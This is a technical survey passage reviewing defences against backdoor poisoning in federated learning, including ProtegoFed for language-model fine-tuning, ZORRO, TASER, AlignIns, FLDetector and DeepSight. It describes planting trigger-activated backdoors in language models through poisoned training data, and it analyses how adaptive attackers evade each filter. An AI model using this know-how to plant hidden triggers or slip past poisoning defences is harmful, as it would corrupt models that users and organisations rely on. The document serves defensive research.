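ProtegoFed defends organisations that jointly fine-tune a language model when outsiders have planted poisoned examples in all their datasets. Like FreqFed, it uses the DCT and clustering, but it applies them to single training examples instead of whole models, and the clients discard suspicious examples before training starts. In the paper's main tests, this removed 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced attack success to zero.

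Two other defences apply the DCT in settings that FreqFed wasn't built for. ZORRO protects split learning, in which the server holds only part of the model, and TASER protects swarms of drones that train without a server.

### Poisoned data at honest clients

FreqFed assumes that an attacker controls some clients and that the rest have clean data. The second assumption is doubtful for language models, because companies train them partly on users' conversations, crowdsourced text and public datasets. An outsider who adds poisoned examples to those sources can reach many clients without breaking into any. *IndexGuard* (2026), which presents another defence for federated fine-tuning, also describes this as a way to plant a backdoor.

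A small share of poisoned data is enough to plant a backdoor. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (Zhao, Hu and Liu, 2026), ten honest clients fine-tuned two language models to answer factual questions. When 10% of the training data was poisoned, with the poisoned examples spread over all the clients, the attack success rate was between 93% and 99.5%. With 2% poisoned, it was still above 70%. The trigger could be as ordinary as the word "Firstly".

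Filtering out whole clients can't solve this. In the earlier example, a single attacker raised the average update from 0.1 to 0.19, and the server could at least look for the outlier. If poisoned data at all ten clients instead pushes each update to about 0.19, the average is the same, but no client stands out and dropping any of them barely changes the average.

Zhao and colleagues found that FreqFed and Krum kept attack success close to zero while fewer than half the clients had poisoned data, and failed once most clients did. Rejecting clients is also wasteful here, since 90% of an affected client's data may be clean.

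The same experiments suggest a reason to filter early. The backdoor's share of the combined update rose quickly at the start of training, peaked and then declined. Once a model has learned the backdoor, it makes few errors on poisoned examples, so training on those examples hardly changes it. Updates from affected clients then start to look like clean ones.

### How ProtegoFed filters examples

The clients train low-rank adapters (LoRA). Each adapter is a pair of small matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to a fixed weight matrix *W* to give *W* + *BA*. If *W* is 4,096 by 4,096, *B* can be 4,096 by 4 and *A* 4 by 4,096, so the clients train about 33,000 numbers instead of 17 million.

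A training example's gradient shows how a small change to each parameter would affect the model's error on that example. Poisoned examples all push the model towards the attacker's output, so their gradients should resemble one another and differ from those of clean examples. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (2024) used this idea in GraCeFul, which clusters the gradients after a frequency transform. GraCeFul found nearly all the poisoned examples when one party held all the data.

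GraCeFul works less well when each client has to run it alone. With one dataset split among ten clients, it found only 47% to 79% of the poisoned examples, and attack success stayed between 22% and 92%. Some clients had too few examples to form clear clusters. ProtegoFed therefore adds an exchange with the server:

1. Each client computes the gradient of every training example for a single adapter matrix, the *B* matrix in the model's last layer.
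2. It applies a two-dimensional DCT to each gradient. It then uses UMAP, a method that tries to keep similar points close together, to reduce each result to two numbers.
3. It clusters the resulting points with HDBSCAN and with a second algorithm that always makes two groups, and keeps whichever result has better-separated clusters. If neither separates the points well, it treats all its data as clean for now.
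4. It averages the full DCT vectors of the examples in its largest cluster and sends this centre to the server.
5. The server clusters the clients' centres, averages those in the largest cluster, and sends the resulting global centre to every client.
6. Each client adds the global centre to its own data as one more point and clusters again. It keeps the examples that land in the same cluster as the global centre and drops the rest.

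Ordinary federated training then begins on the remaining data. The clients never send their examples to the server, but the server sees each client's centre separately.

Steps 4 to 6 matter most for a client whose data are mainly poisoned. Its largest cluster in step 3 is the poisoned one, so the client would discard the clean examples if it worked alone. The global centre corrects this if the largest group of clients has clean centres. In one test, 10% of the data was poisoned for 40% of clients, and 70% was poisoned for the rest. The correction raised the share of poisoned examples that the clients found from 11% to 99%.

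That test's setup helped the defence because the heavily poisoned clients fell into two equal groups, with different triggers and target outputs, and neither was as large as the clean group. If a single attacker had poisoned them all in the same way, the poisoned centres could have formed the largest cluster, and the correction would then have misdirected every client.

#### Does the DCT matter?

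ProtegoFed probably doesn't need the DCT. Unlike FreqFed, it keeps all the coefficients of an orthonormal DCT, so UMAP receives the same distances as it would from the raw gradients. Averaging the vectors before or after the transform makes no difference either. Without step 2's transform, the clients should drop the same examples, apart from differences caused by rounding and UMAP's randomness.

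The method's success therefore supports clustering the gradients of single examples, but not looking at frequencies. The choice of parameters matters much more. On the WebQA dataset, using the last layer's *B* matrix exposed all the poisoned examples, compared with 28% for the first layer's *B* matrix and 37% for the last layer's *A* matrix.

*ProtegoFed* attributes the poor result for *A* to its random starting values, but a simpler explanation is that *B* starts at zero. The gradient for *A* is a product that includes *B*, so before training that gradient is zero for every example and the clients have nothing to cluster. This fits the published scores, which imply that about 8% of the examples flagged using *A* were poisoned, roughly what random flagging would achieve when 10% of the data are poisoned.

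### ProtegoFed's results

The main tests divided each of four question-answering datasets evenly among 25 clients, with 10% of every client's data poisoned. The attacker wanted the model's answers to include an added sentence with a malicious link. The four kinds of trigger were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words placed in different parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. The table below shows attack success in per cent, averaged over the four.

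| Dataset | No defence | FreqFed | GraCeFul | ProtegoFed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 76.8 | 74.2 | 43.1 | 0 |
| FreebaseQA | 80.1 | 79.6 | 0 | 0 |
| CoQA | 98.7 | 98.4 | 28.1 | 0 |
| NQ | 99.4 | 79.6 | 9.3 | 0 |

FreqFed made almost no difference on three of the datasets. Its lower average on NQ comes entirely from the biblical style, where simpler rules such as the median did even better.

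ProtegoFed's lowest recall was 92%, on WebQA with the trigger words spread across the prompt. Precision in that test works out at about 75%, so about a quarter of the examples that clients dropped were clean, but these made up only about 3% of their clean data. When no data was poisoned, filtering lowered main-task accuracy by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points. ProtegoFed also reduced attack success to zero on nine language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, although nearly half of the examples dropped with the smallest model were clean.

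In harder tests, the share of poisoned data varied between clients and was above half for some. Recall still averaged 99%, compared with about 50% without the global correction. But each test used a single dataset, so all the clients had broadly similar questions. If a law firm and a hospital trained a model together, their clean examples might form separate clusters, and these tests don't show whether ProtegoFed would keep both.

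The computation adds little time because it happens only once. The first clustering step took 12.43 seconds, the server's clustering 0.07 seconds and the final correction 0.39 seconds, together about 1% of the total training time. Training then finished sooner than without the defence because there were fewer examples.

The test against an adaptive attacker has the same flaw as one of FreqFed's tests. The attacker linked one trigger to four different outputs to make the poisoned examples harder to separate from clean ones. ProtegoFed's recall fell to 62%, but the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time even without a defence. *ProtegoFed* cites this as evidence that a backdoor can't both work and escape the filter. One failed attempt is weak evidence, and the drop in recall shows the filter can miss a large share of poisoned examples.

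#### Adding malicious clients

ProtegoFed relies on clients to filter their own data, which a malicious client can refuse to do. In a further test, between 10% and 40% of the clients were malicious. They sent centres made from poisoned examples to the server, skipped the filtering, and returned models trained on poisoned data. As before, 10% of the honest clients' data was also poisoned.

Attack success was about 98% both without a defence and with FreqFed alone. ProtegoFed alone kept it at zero when 10% of clients were malicious, but attack success rose to 40% when the share of malicious clients was also 40%. Using ProtegoFed and FreqFed together brought it back to zero.

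The two methods seem to complement each other. When FreqFed runs alone, the honest clients' models also contain the backdoor, so FreqFed can't use them as a clean reference. ProtegoFed cleans the honest clients' data, finding at least 99% of their poisoned examples in every version of this test. FreqFed can then separate their models from the malicious ones.

The result is promising for organisations that face both threats, but the malicious clients didn't try to make their models resemble honest ones. In tests by Dai and colleagues, FreqFed failed against attackers who did, with fewer of them in each round, and the combination would probably fail under the same conditions.

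### ZORRO: proving that a client ran the check

In the version of split learning that ZORRO protects, the client holds the model's first few and last few layers, and the server holds the large middle part. The client and server exchange intermediate results during training. When one client finishes, it hands its layers to the next client, which continues training them.

FreqFed's approach doesn't fit this arrangement. Clients train one after another from different starting points, so there is no batch of comparable models to cluster. The server also mustn't see the clients' layers, because someone with the complete model could infer things about the training data from it.

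*SafeSplit* handles this by inspecting the middle layers, which the server already has. After each client's turn, the server compares changes in those layers by their frequencies and by how far the layers have rotated. If the latest version looks poisoned, the server goes back through earlier ones until it finds one it considers clean. Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues (2025) object in *ZORRO* that this puts a heavy computational load on the server. Their team, which includes designers of FreqFed and SafeSplit, moved the check to the clients.

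Each client receives three earlier versions of the client-side layers and trains a fourth. For each version, the client applies the DCT to the update that produced it and sums the absolute values of the low-frequency coefficients to get a risk score. The client deletes the version with the highest score, and the next client continues from the one with the lowest.

The score measures how much a client changed the low-frequency components of its layers. The reasoning is that a backdoor contradicts what the model has already learned, so adding one should change the model more than further honest training would.

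To keep training from stalling, the client multiplies the newest version's score by 0.7 and divides the oldest version's by 0.7. Suppose all three earlier versions score 10, so the oldest counts as 14.3. A new version that also scores 10 counts as 7, so it becomes the next starting point and the client deletes the oldest. A new version that scores 30 counts as 21, and the client deletes it. One that scores 17 counts as 11.9, so the client keeps it, but the next client trains from an earlier version with a lower score.

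#### Checking the check

A malicious client could lie about the scores, so ZORRO requires a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic way to show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs. Both the server and the next client must verify the proof, so a malicious next client can't approve a false one alone.

Computing the DCT inside such a proof would be very slow, so ZORRO uses a shortcut called Freivalds' algorithm. If *M* is the matrix of parameters and *C* the fixed matrix of cosines, the DCT is $D = CMC^{\top}$. The verifier picks a random vector *r*, and the proof checks only that

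$$Dr = C(M(C^{\top}r))$$

If we multiply from right to left, each step multiplies a matrix by a vector. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, that takes a million multiplications, while multiplying two matrices of that size in the ordinary way takes a billion. An incorrect *D* has only a small chance of passing, and repeating the check with new vectors makes that chance smaller. Sheybani and colleagues found the check about a hundred times faster than computing the DCT inside the proof.

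The proof covers the scoring and the deletion, but not the data the client trained on. A poisoned version with a low risk score would pass with a valid proof, so the protection depends on how well the score identifies poisoned versions.

#### ZORRO's results

In the standard test, two of ten clients were malicious and 75% of their data was poisoned. On CIFAR-10, attack success fell from 93.3% to 4.5%, close to the 3.7% for an unattacked model. Main-task accuracy was 73.0%, compared with 74.6% without an attack. Attack success stayed low with up to 1,000 clients and with heavily skewed data.

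Attack success ended below 5% on five of the six datasets but was 37% on MNIST, although the paper's summary claims that ZORRO reduces it to less than 6%. Sheybani and colleagues attribute the MNIST result to one of three runs, in which a clean model happened to give triggered images the attacker's label. That is plausible, because the clients deleted every poisoned version they had. But attack success on MNIST was 0% with a hypothetical filter that always identified poisoned versions correctly, and three runs are too few to tell whether the explanation is right.

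Adaptive attackers did little better. One who tried to control the changes at particular frequencies achieved 3.2%, and another who disguised the update with noise achieved 6.2%. These runs started from a model that honest clients had already trained for three rounds, which gave ZORRO a clean version to fall back on. When no such model exists, a separate start-up procedure is meant to supply one. Every client trains from the same random model, and the last client picks the version with the lowest risk score. This procedure chose an honest client's version in every experiment, even when malicious clients trained first.

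A simplified version of SafeSplit's frequency comparison left attack success at 12.2% and reduced main-task accuracy to 61.5%. This isn't a fair test of SafeSplit, which inspects different layers and also measures rotation. The comparison also omits the most informative baseline, a score based on the plain length of each update, so it doesn't show whether the DCT adds anything.

ZORRO adds modest overhead for small client-side models. The proof adds less than ten seconds for a million parameters, and memory use stayed below 1 GB. However, the timings come from a large server, while split learning is meant for clients with little computing power.

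### TASER: removing frequencies without a server

Drones in a swarm may have no reliable link to a central server, so each one exchanges updates only with the drones nearby. Each drone therefore sees too few updates to tell reliably which are unusual. *TASER* (Huang and Yang, 2026) has each drone accept only the frequencies that seem important for its own training, whoever sends them, rather than try to identify attackers.

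A drone first computes gradients on several small batches of its data and applies the DCT to each. It then scores every frequency *k*:

$$s_k = \alpha \sum_b g_{b,k}^2 + (1-\alpha)\left|\sum_b g_{b,k}\right|$$

$g_{b,k}$ is the coefficient for batch *b*, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is large when a frequency has a lot of energy, and the second is large when its coefficients have a consistent sign across batches. With α = 0.5, coefficients of 2, 2 and 2 give a score of 9, while 2, −2 and 2 give 7.

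The drone keeps the highest-scoring 10% to 20% of frequencies and requests only those coefficients from its neighbours. It combines the replies, reverses the DCT and updates its model. The drone never receives any part of a backdoor that lies in the other frequencies, and the drones also transmit less data.

This works only if backdoors and the main task mostly use different frequencies. Huang and Yang compared 50 honest and 50 malicious clients over 400 rounds and found that a stealthy attack concentrated its energy at middle frequencies. They reason that such an attacker has to imitate honest updates at low frequencies and avoid conspicuous changes at high ones. FreqFed concludes instead that a backdoor must change the low frequencies. The two findings needn't conflict, because they involve different attacks, and TASER transforms gradients while FreqFed transforms complete models. But neither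 supports a general rule about which frequencies backdoors use.

Huang and Yang also argue that FreqFed offers no significant improvement over FLAME because the DCT preserves distances, but they overlook the coefficients that FreqFed discards. TASER's results also depend on which coefficients it discards, so the transform does affect them. The experiments don't test whether the DCT is a better choice than keeping the most important raw parameters.

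The tests used 200 clients, 20% of them malicious, and drew ten per round for 100 rounds. TASER kept attack success below 20% on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST against two stealthy attacks. Main-task accuracy fell by about 5% on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on EMNIST. FreqFed did better than most of the other defences, but whenever it chose a cluster with many attackers, attack success jumped. TASER had no such jumps because it doesn't choose between clients.

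The results depended heavily on how many frequencies the clients kept. On CIFAR-10, keeping 10% worked best, reducing attack success to about 15%. At 30% the backdoor partly survived, and at 5% the main task suffered badly. An operator would have to choose this setting without knowing the trigger, and so couldn't measure attack success. The experiments stopped after 100 rounds and didn't include an attacker who knew how TASER selects frequencies.

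## AlignIns and FLDetector: checking the direction and history of updates

AlignIns and FLDetector are static defences that inspect clients' updates without a frequency transform. AlignIns looks for updates whose direction is unusual compared with others in the same round. FLDetector predicts each client's next update from its past behaviour and measures the prediction error.

AlignIns did very well in its designers' tests and fairly well in a retest by a rival team. FLDetector, from 2022, requires each client to take part often, which isn't possible in many federations.

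### How AlignIns scores an update

*Identifying Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Anomaly Detection* (Mi, Sun and colleagues, 2022) pointed out that attackers can train their models to look normal on a single overall measure, such as length or angle. FreqFed's designers later made the same point. AlignIns, the defence proposed in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2025), gives every update two scores, one from an overall measure and one from a finer measure.

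The first score is the cosine of the angle between client *k*'s update and the current global model:

$$\omega_k = \frac{\Delta_k \cdot w_t}{\|\Delta_k\|\,\|w_t\|}$$

The score is positive if the update tends to lengthen the model's parameter vector and negative if it tends to shorten it. Because malicious clients are also training for the backdoor, Xu and colleagues expect their scores to be similar to one another and different from those of honest clients.

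This measure is coarse because updates that point in opposite directions can get the same score. If the global model is (3, 4), the updates (−0.4, 0.3) and (0.4, −0.3) both score 0.

The second score looks at signs. For each parameter, the server takes a vote on whether clients increased or decreased it, and the majority gives the principal sign:

$$p_j = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j})\Big)$$

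The server then finds the parameters that each client changed most, by default the top 30%. The client's score is the share of these whose sign matches the majority's. If $T_k$ is the set of client *k*'s top parameters and $r$ is their number, then

$$\rho_k = \frac{1}{r}\,\#\{\,j \in T_k : \operatorname{sgn}(\Delta_{k,j}) = p_j\,\}$$

Suppose four clients train a model with five parameters, client D is malicious, and the server checks each client's two largest changes.

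| Client | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Matches in top two | Matches in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.2 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
| C | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| D | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Majority sign | + | − | + | + | − | | |

D agrees with the majority on three parameters, but it barely changed those. Both of its large changes go against the majority, so it scores 0 while the others score 1. If the server counted all five parameters, D would score 0.6, close to C's 0.8.

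#### The outlier rule

For each score, the server measures how far a client is from the median, in standard deviations:

$$z_k = \frac{x_k - \operatorname{median}(x)}{\sigma}$$

The server rejects any client whose $z_k$ is above 1 or below −1 on either score. In the example, the sign scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, with a median of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.43. D's score is 2.3 standard deviations below the median, so the server rejects it. Because there is also an upper limit, the server can reject an update for agreeing too closely with the majority.

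Because neither score depends on an update's length, the server then clips the accepted updates to their median length before averaging them.

A limit of one standard deviation is strict. If honest clients' scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the clients would fall outside the limit on each score, and more than half would fall outside it on at least one if the scores were independent. The rule also rejects at least one client in nearly every round, even when nobody is attacking, because the client farthest from the median is almost always more than one standard deviation away.

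### AlignIns's results

The main tests used 20 clients, four of them malicious, and all 20 trained in every round. The attackers put a plus-shaped trigger on 30% or 50% of their images. The table below gives results for non-IID data, in per cent. Attack success is the average over both poisoning levels and three attacks: a fixed trigger, a split trigger and Neurotoxin. Accuracy is main-task accuracy without an attack.

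| Defence | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 attack success | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60.2 | 85.1 | 98.9 | 63.3 |
| Multi-Krum | 37.8 | 70.9 | 66.8 | 45.1 |
| FoolsGold | 35.8 | 86.0 | 70.2 | 62.8 |
| RLR | 1.4 | 59.9 | 42.0 | 35.8 |
| Lockdown | 5.2 | 84.1 | 16.9 | 60.9 |
| AlignIns | 1.9 | 83.8 | 0.7 | 59.2 |
| Perfect filter | 1.8 | 85.1 | 0.6 | 63.3 |

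RLR reverses the server's step on parameters where clients disagree about the sign, and Lockdown has each client train only part of the model. The perfect filter is a hypothetical one that removes exactly the malicious updates. (The averages here come from the individual results, which don't always match the averages that Xu and colleagues published.)

AlignIns stopped the backdoors almost as well as the perfect filter. It reduced accuracy by about one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and four on CIFAR-100, probably because it rejected honest clients. Xu and colleagues don't report precision or recall, so it isn't clear how many it rejected.

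AlignIns gave similar results in other tests. When the server drew 20 of 100 clients per round, attack success on non-IID CIFAR-10 was 1.9% with AlignIns, while the backdoor succeeded almost every time against FoolsGold and Lockdown. AlignIns also kept attack success at or below 0.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a larger image dataset. Against an attack that optimises its trigger, the success rate reached at most 5.2%, on the most skewed data in that test.

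On Sentiment140, a dataset of tweets, attack success was 41%, compared with 42% with the perfect filter. Both rates were high because the model was only 69% accurate on ordinary tweets, so it often gave the attacker's label by mistake.

AlignIns is also cheap to run. It added 0.13 seconds per round, compared with 4.02 seconds for a defence that combines three distance measures.

#### A retest with more attackers

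In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared AlignIns with their own defence, FedDAB, when 30% to 50% of clients were malicious. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the attack success rate against AlignIns was about 3% with 30% malicious clients and 7% to 8% with 50%. FedDAB kept the rate between 3% and 4% with 50% malicious clients.

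These figures are good for a defence that assumes an honest majority, and the team that reported them had no reason to exaggerate the defence's performance. But a trigger can still cause errors when the attack success rate is low. With half the clients malicious, the model labelled triggered images correctly only about half the time, down from about two thirds with 30% malicious. Zhang and colleagues also measured these results in the round with the highest accuracy on untriggered images, so the backdoor may have been stronger in other rounds.

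### What makes AlignIns work

AlignIns depends heavily on clipping. Xu and colleagues removed parts of the defence and measured how often a fixed-trigger backdoor succeeded on CIFAR-10:

| Parts in use | IID | Non-IID |
|---|---|---|
| Sign check only | 2.9 | 94.1 |
| Direction check only | 3.8 | 77.6 |
| Both checks | 2.0 | 47.0 |
| Both checks and clipping | 2.4 | 1.7 |

On IID data, either check alone was enough. On non-IID data, the backdoor still succeeded 47% of the time with both checks, and adding clipping cut that to 1.7%. Xu and colleagues didn't test clipping without the checks. When Dai and colleagues tested clipping alone, attacks still succeeded 77% of the time on average, so the checks probably contribute, but the set-ups were too different to show how much.

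The evidence for looking only at large changes is weaker. With both checks but no clipping, attack success was 47% when the server used the top 30% of parameters, 78% with the top 50% and 62% with the top 70%. If small changes only added noise, attack success should have been highest with the top 70%.

Raising the limits on the two scores from 1 to 2 standard deviations increased attack success on CIFAR-10 from 1.7% to 57% for the fixed trigger, and from 2.3% to 81% for an attack that keeps the malicious model within a set distance of the global one.

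A stricter limit can also weaken the defense. When Xu and colleagues halved the limit on the direction score alone, the second attack's success rate rose from 2.3% to 64%. The malicious updates may have been closer to the median than many honest ones, so the stricter limit may have removed mainly honest clients. On CIFAR-100, however, every setting they tried kept attack success below 1%. As with TASER's settings, an operator would have trouble finding the right limits without knowing the trigger.

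### What the robustness proof assumes

Xu and colleagues prove that AlignIns's combined update stays within a certain distance of the honest clients' average. With *n* clients, *m* of them malicious, the expected squared distance is at most

$$\kappa = \left(1+\frac{m}{n-2m}\right)\left[\left(\frac{2}{\epsilon}+1\right)(2\bar{\nu}+\bar{\zeta})+8c^2\right]$$

Here $\bar{\nu}$ measures the random variation in honest clients' gradients, $\bar{\zeta}$ measures how much their data differ, and *c* is the clipping limit. The proof assumes that $\bar{\nu}$ and $\bar{\zeta}$ are bounded, that clients use a small enough learning rate, and that the server accepts at least *n* − 2*m* updates. It also assumes that *m* is less than *n*/(3 + ε) for some positive ε, so fewer than a third of the clients can be malicious.

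The bound gets worse quickly near that limit. With 4 malicious clients out of 20, ε can be almost 2, which makes the factor 2/ε + 1 about 2. With 6 malicious clients, ε must be below 1/3, so the factor is more than 7.

The proof gives little support to AlignIns in particular, because it doesn't use the two scores. It assumes only clipping and a filter that accepts enough updates. A server could meet the second condition by setting the limits high enough to accept every update, but in the experiments loose limits let backdoors through. The bound is also on the distance between parameters, and a small change in parameters may be enough for a backdoor.

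A second result bounds how far the global model can drift from an unattacked one over all of training. If the server's learning rate stays at 1 for 150 rounds, the bound includes a factor of at least 2 to the power of 150, which makes it too large to be useful. The bound is more informative when the learning rate shrinks quickly.

### FLDetector: predicting the next update

AlignIns evaluates each round independently. Xu and colleagues assume that clients submit their updates anonymously, so the server has no record of each client's earlier updates.

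FedDAB extends the sign check to include each client's recent history. For each parameter, the server adds the sign of a client's new update to the three signs it last stored for that client, and stores the sign of the total. Taken literally, the published formula can stop responding to new updates. If all three stored signs are positive, a new negative one reduces the total from 3 to 2, so the server stores another positive sign. A client that turned malicious later would keep its old stored signs on such parameters.

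*FLDetector* (2022) uses a client's history more directly. An honest client trains on roughly the same data each time, so its gradient should change between rounds only because the global model has moved. The mean value theorem from calculus describes that change:

$$g_k^t = g_k^{t-1} + H_k^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

$g_k^t$ is client *k*'s gradient in round *t*. $H_k^t$ is the client's Hessian, averaged along the path between the two global models. The Hessian is a matrix that describes how the gradient changes as each parameter changes.

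The server can't compute this matrix without the client's data, and for a model with a million parameters it would have a trillion entries. FLDetector therefore uses one approximate Hessian for all clients. It estimates this with L-BFGS, a standard method that compares recent movements of the global model with the changes in the combined update, and never writes out the full matrix. The prediction is then

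$$\hat{g}_k^t = g_k^{t-1} + \hat{H}^t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

If a global model with one parameter has moved by 0.1 since a client sent a gradient of −0.5, and the approximate Hessian is 2, the server predicts that the client's next gradient will be −0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = −0.3. An honest client might send −0.28, giving a prediction error of 0.02. An attacker who sends −0.9 produces an error of 0.6.

One large error could be chance, so the server divides each client's error by the sum of all clients' errors and averages the result over the last *N* rounds:

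$$s_k^t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\frac{\|\hat{g}_k^{t-i}-g_k^{t-i}\|}{\sum_j \|\hat{g}_j^{t-i}-g_j^{t-i}\|}$$

It then tests whether the scores form more than one group. If they do, it splits the clients into two groups and flags the group with the higher average score. The server removes the flagged clients and restarts training. FLDetector neither adds noise nor tests a model's outputs, though later papers sometimes cite it as a defence that does.

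The original experiments tested FLDetector against untargeted and backdoor attacks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FEMNIST, a handwriting dataset divided by writer. FLDetector identified malicious clients accurately in most experiments, and the remaining clients could then train accurate models using robust averaging rules. With plain averaging, however, two backdoors still worked on MNIST.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Every client took part in every round of the experiments, and later tests found FLDetector much less reliable on non-IID data, including those in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024).

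### When direction and history mislead

#### Honest clients with unusual data

Like other filters, AlignIns can reject honest clients whose data is unusual. If client D in the sign example were an honest hospital with a rare mix of patients, it could send the same numbers, and the server would reject its update, possibly in every round.

FLDetector is fairer in principle, because a client can be unlike the others as long as it is predictable, but using the same Hessian for every client undermines this. Suppose the client in the one-parameter example has unusual data and its own Hessian is 5 instead of 2. Its honest gradient is −0.5 + 5 × 0.1 = 0, and the prediction error is 0.3, half the attacker's. The client will tend to have large errors in later rounds too, so averaging over time doesn't help it.

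#### Clients that the server rarely sees

A detector that relies on a client's past updates needs enough of them. Behfar and Mortier (2026), in *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training*, work out how often a detector will lack data when each client takes part at random. If a client takes part in each round with probability *q*, it appears *qT* times in *T* rounds on average. The probability that it appears fewer than *m* times is at least 1 − *qT*/*m*.

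If ten of 100 clients take part in each round, a client appears about five times in 50 rounds. If a detector needs ten observations of each client, at least half the clients will fall short by the formula. The exact figure is about 98%. In a system with a billion phones, few clients would ever appear twice.

FLDetector's predictions also get worse when a client misses rounds, because the global model may have moved a long way since the client last took part, and an approximate Hessian is less accurate over longer distances. AlignIns avoids both problems because it uses only information from the current round.

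#### Attackers who stay close to honest updates

A subtle attacker takes longer to detect from history. In Behfar and Mortier's analysis, the number of observations needed grows with the square of the ratio of the noise to the attacker's bias. For a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, a server needs about 8 observations if the bias equals the typical noise, and about 31 if the bias is half that size.

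FLDetector may miss some attackers no matter how many rounds it checks. The mean value theorem holds for any fixed dataset, including a poisoned one, so a client that trains normally on the same poisoned data each round is about as predictable as an honest client. FLDetector has a better chance of catching model poisoning, because an attacker who multiplies an update by ten also multiplies much of the prediction error. Its theoretical guarantee covers an even easier case, in which the data are IID and attackers reverse their honest updates.

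Xu and colleagues tested AlignIns against two adaptive attackers, one who copied the signs of an honest update and one who matched the majority's signs. Neither attack had a success rate above 2.4%. The second failed because its perfect agreement with the majority was suspicious. But both attackers targeted only the sign check, and the paper doesn't report how well the attacks worked without a defence. *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) argues that an attacker who knows how AlignIns works can satisfy both of its checks and still plant a backdoor.

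Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) try to catch such attackers with FAROS, a defence whose filter becomes more sensitive when updates look alike. It raises the size of every normalised parameter change to a power and keeps its sign. A power of 2 turns changes of 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger one dominates the update's direction. The power is close to a preset maximum when the round's updates point in similar directions, and falls towards 1 as they spread out. The server then averages a core group of the most mutually similar updates and accepts the clients whose updates are closest to that average. In the paper's main results table, which covers tests with 200 clients on CIFAR-10 and EMNIST, three attacks had success rates of 0.5% to 3.8% against FAROS and 1.6% to 16.1% against Scope, an earlier defence with a fixed power. However, the paper's text gives different figures for some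 of the same tests, and in one case they reduce FAROS's lead over Scope from 12 percentage points to 0.3. Without the core group, the adaptive power also did worse than Scope, with 8.2% attack success against 6.0% in the harder of two tests.

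## DeepSight: testing models on random inputs

DeepSight combines static and dynamic inspection. The server examines how each client changed the output layer, and also runs every local model on random noise and compares the scores with the global model's. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) designed *DeepSight* to avoid rejecting honest clients just for having unusual data. The server therefore tries to estimate which labels each client trained on, and treats the client as suspicious if there are very few.

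The reasoning is that a backdoor has to be strong to survive averaging and clipping. To make it strong, the attacker needs many poisoned examples, all with the attacker's chosen label. A malicious client's training data should therefore be less varied than an honest client's, with one label dominating.

In the original tests, DeepSight kept attack success at or near the level of a clean model. But in several of them its filter missed every attacker, and other parts of the defence kept attack success low. The random-input test was the least reliable of DeepSight's measurements.

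### What the server measures

#### Update energy

A classifier's output layer has one neuron per label. Training on an example usually changes the parameters of that label's neuron more than those of the others, so a label that occurs often leaves a large total change. If $\Delta b_i$ is the change to neuron *i*'s bias and $\Delta w_{i,h}$ is the change to its connection from neuron *h* in the layer before, the neuron's update energy and its share of the total are

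$$E_i = |\Delta b_i| + \sum_h |\Delta w_{i,h}|, \qquad C_i = \frac{E_i^2}{\sum_j E_j^2}$$

Suppose a model has three labels and a malicious client's energies are 1, 1 and 4. The squares are 1, 1 and 16, so the shares are about 0.06, 0.06 and 0.89. An honest client with energies of 3, 3 and 4 has shares of about 0.26, 0.26 and 0.47. An attacker can't disguise the shares by enlarging or shrinking the whole update, because every energy changes by the same factor and the shares stay the same.

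#### Score ratios on random inputs

The server has no data of its own, so it generates 20,000 random inputs. It runs the local and global models on each one, divides the local model's score for every label by the global model's, and averages the results. For label *i*, with *M* random inputs $s_m$, the average ratio is

$$D_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{f_i(s_m;\, w_{t+1}^k)}{f_i(s_m;\, w_t)}$$

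The table below shows invented scores for a three-label model and a client that trained mostly on the third label.

| Random input | Global model's scores | Local model's scores | Ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.42, 0.25, 0.33 | 0.83, 0.83, 1.67 |
| Second | 0.10, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.09, 0.73, 0.18 | 0.91, 0.91, 1.82 |
| Average | | | 0.87, 0.87, 1.74 |

Both models predict the first label for the first input and the second label for the second, so their predictions are identical. But for both inputs, the third label's ratio is twice that of each other label.

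The inputs can be meaningless because training on a label tends to raise its score a little on every input. A classifier usually turns raw outputs $z_i$ into scores with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$. If training adds $c_i$ to the raw output for label *i*, whatever the input, then the ratio of the new score to the old one is

$$\frac{p_i'}{p_i} = \frac{e^{c_i}}{\sum_j p_j e^{c_j}}$$

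The denominator depends on the input but is the same for every label, so the ratios' relative sizes depend only on what training added. In the example, $e^{c_3}$ is 2 and the other two factors are 1.

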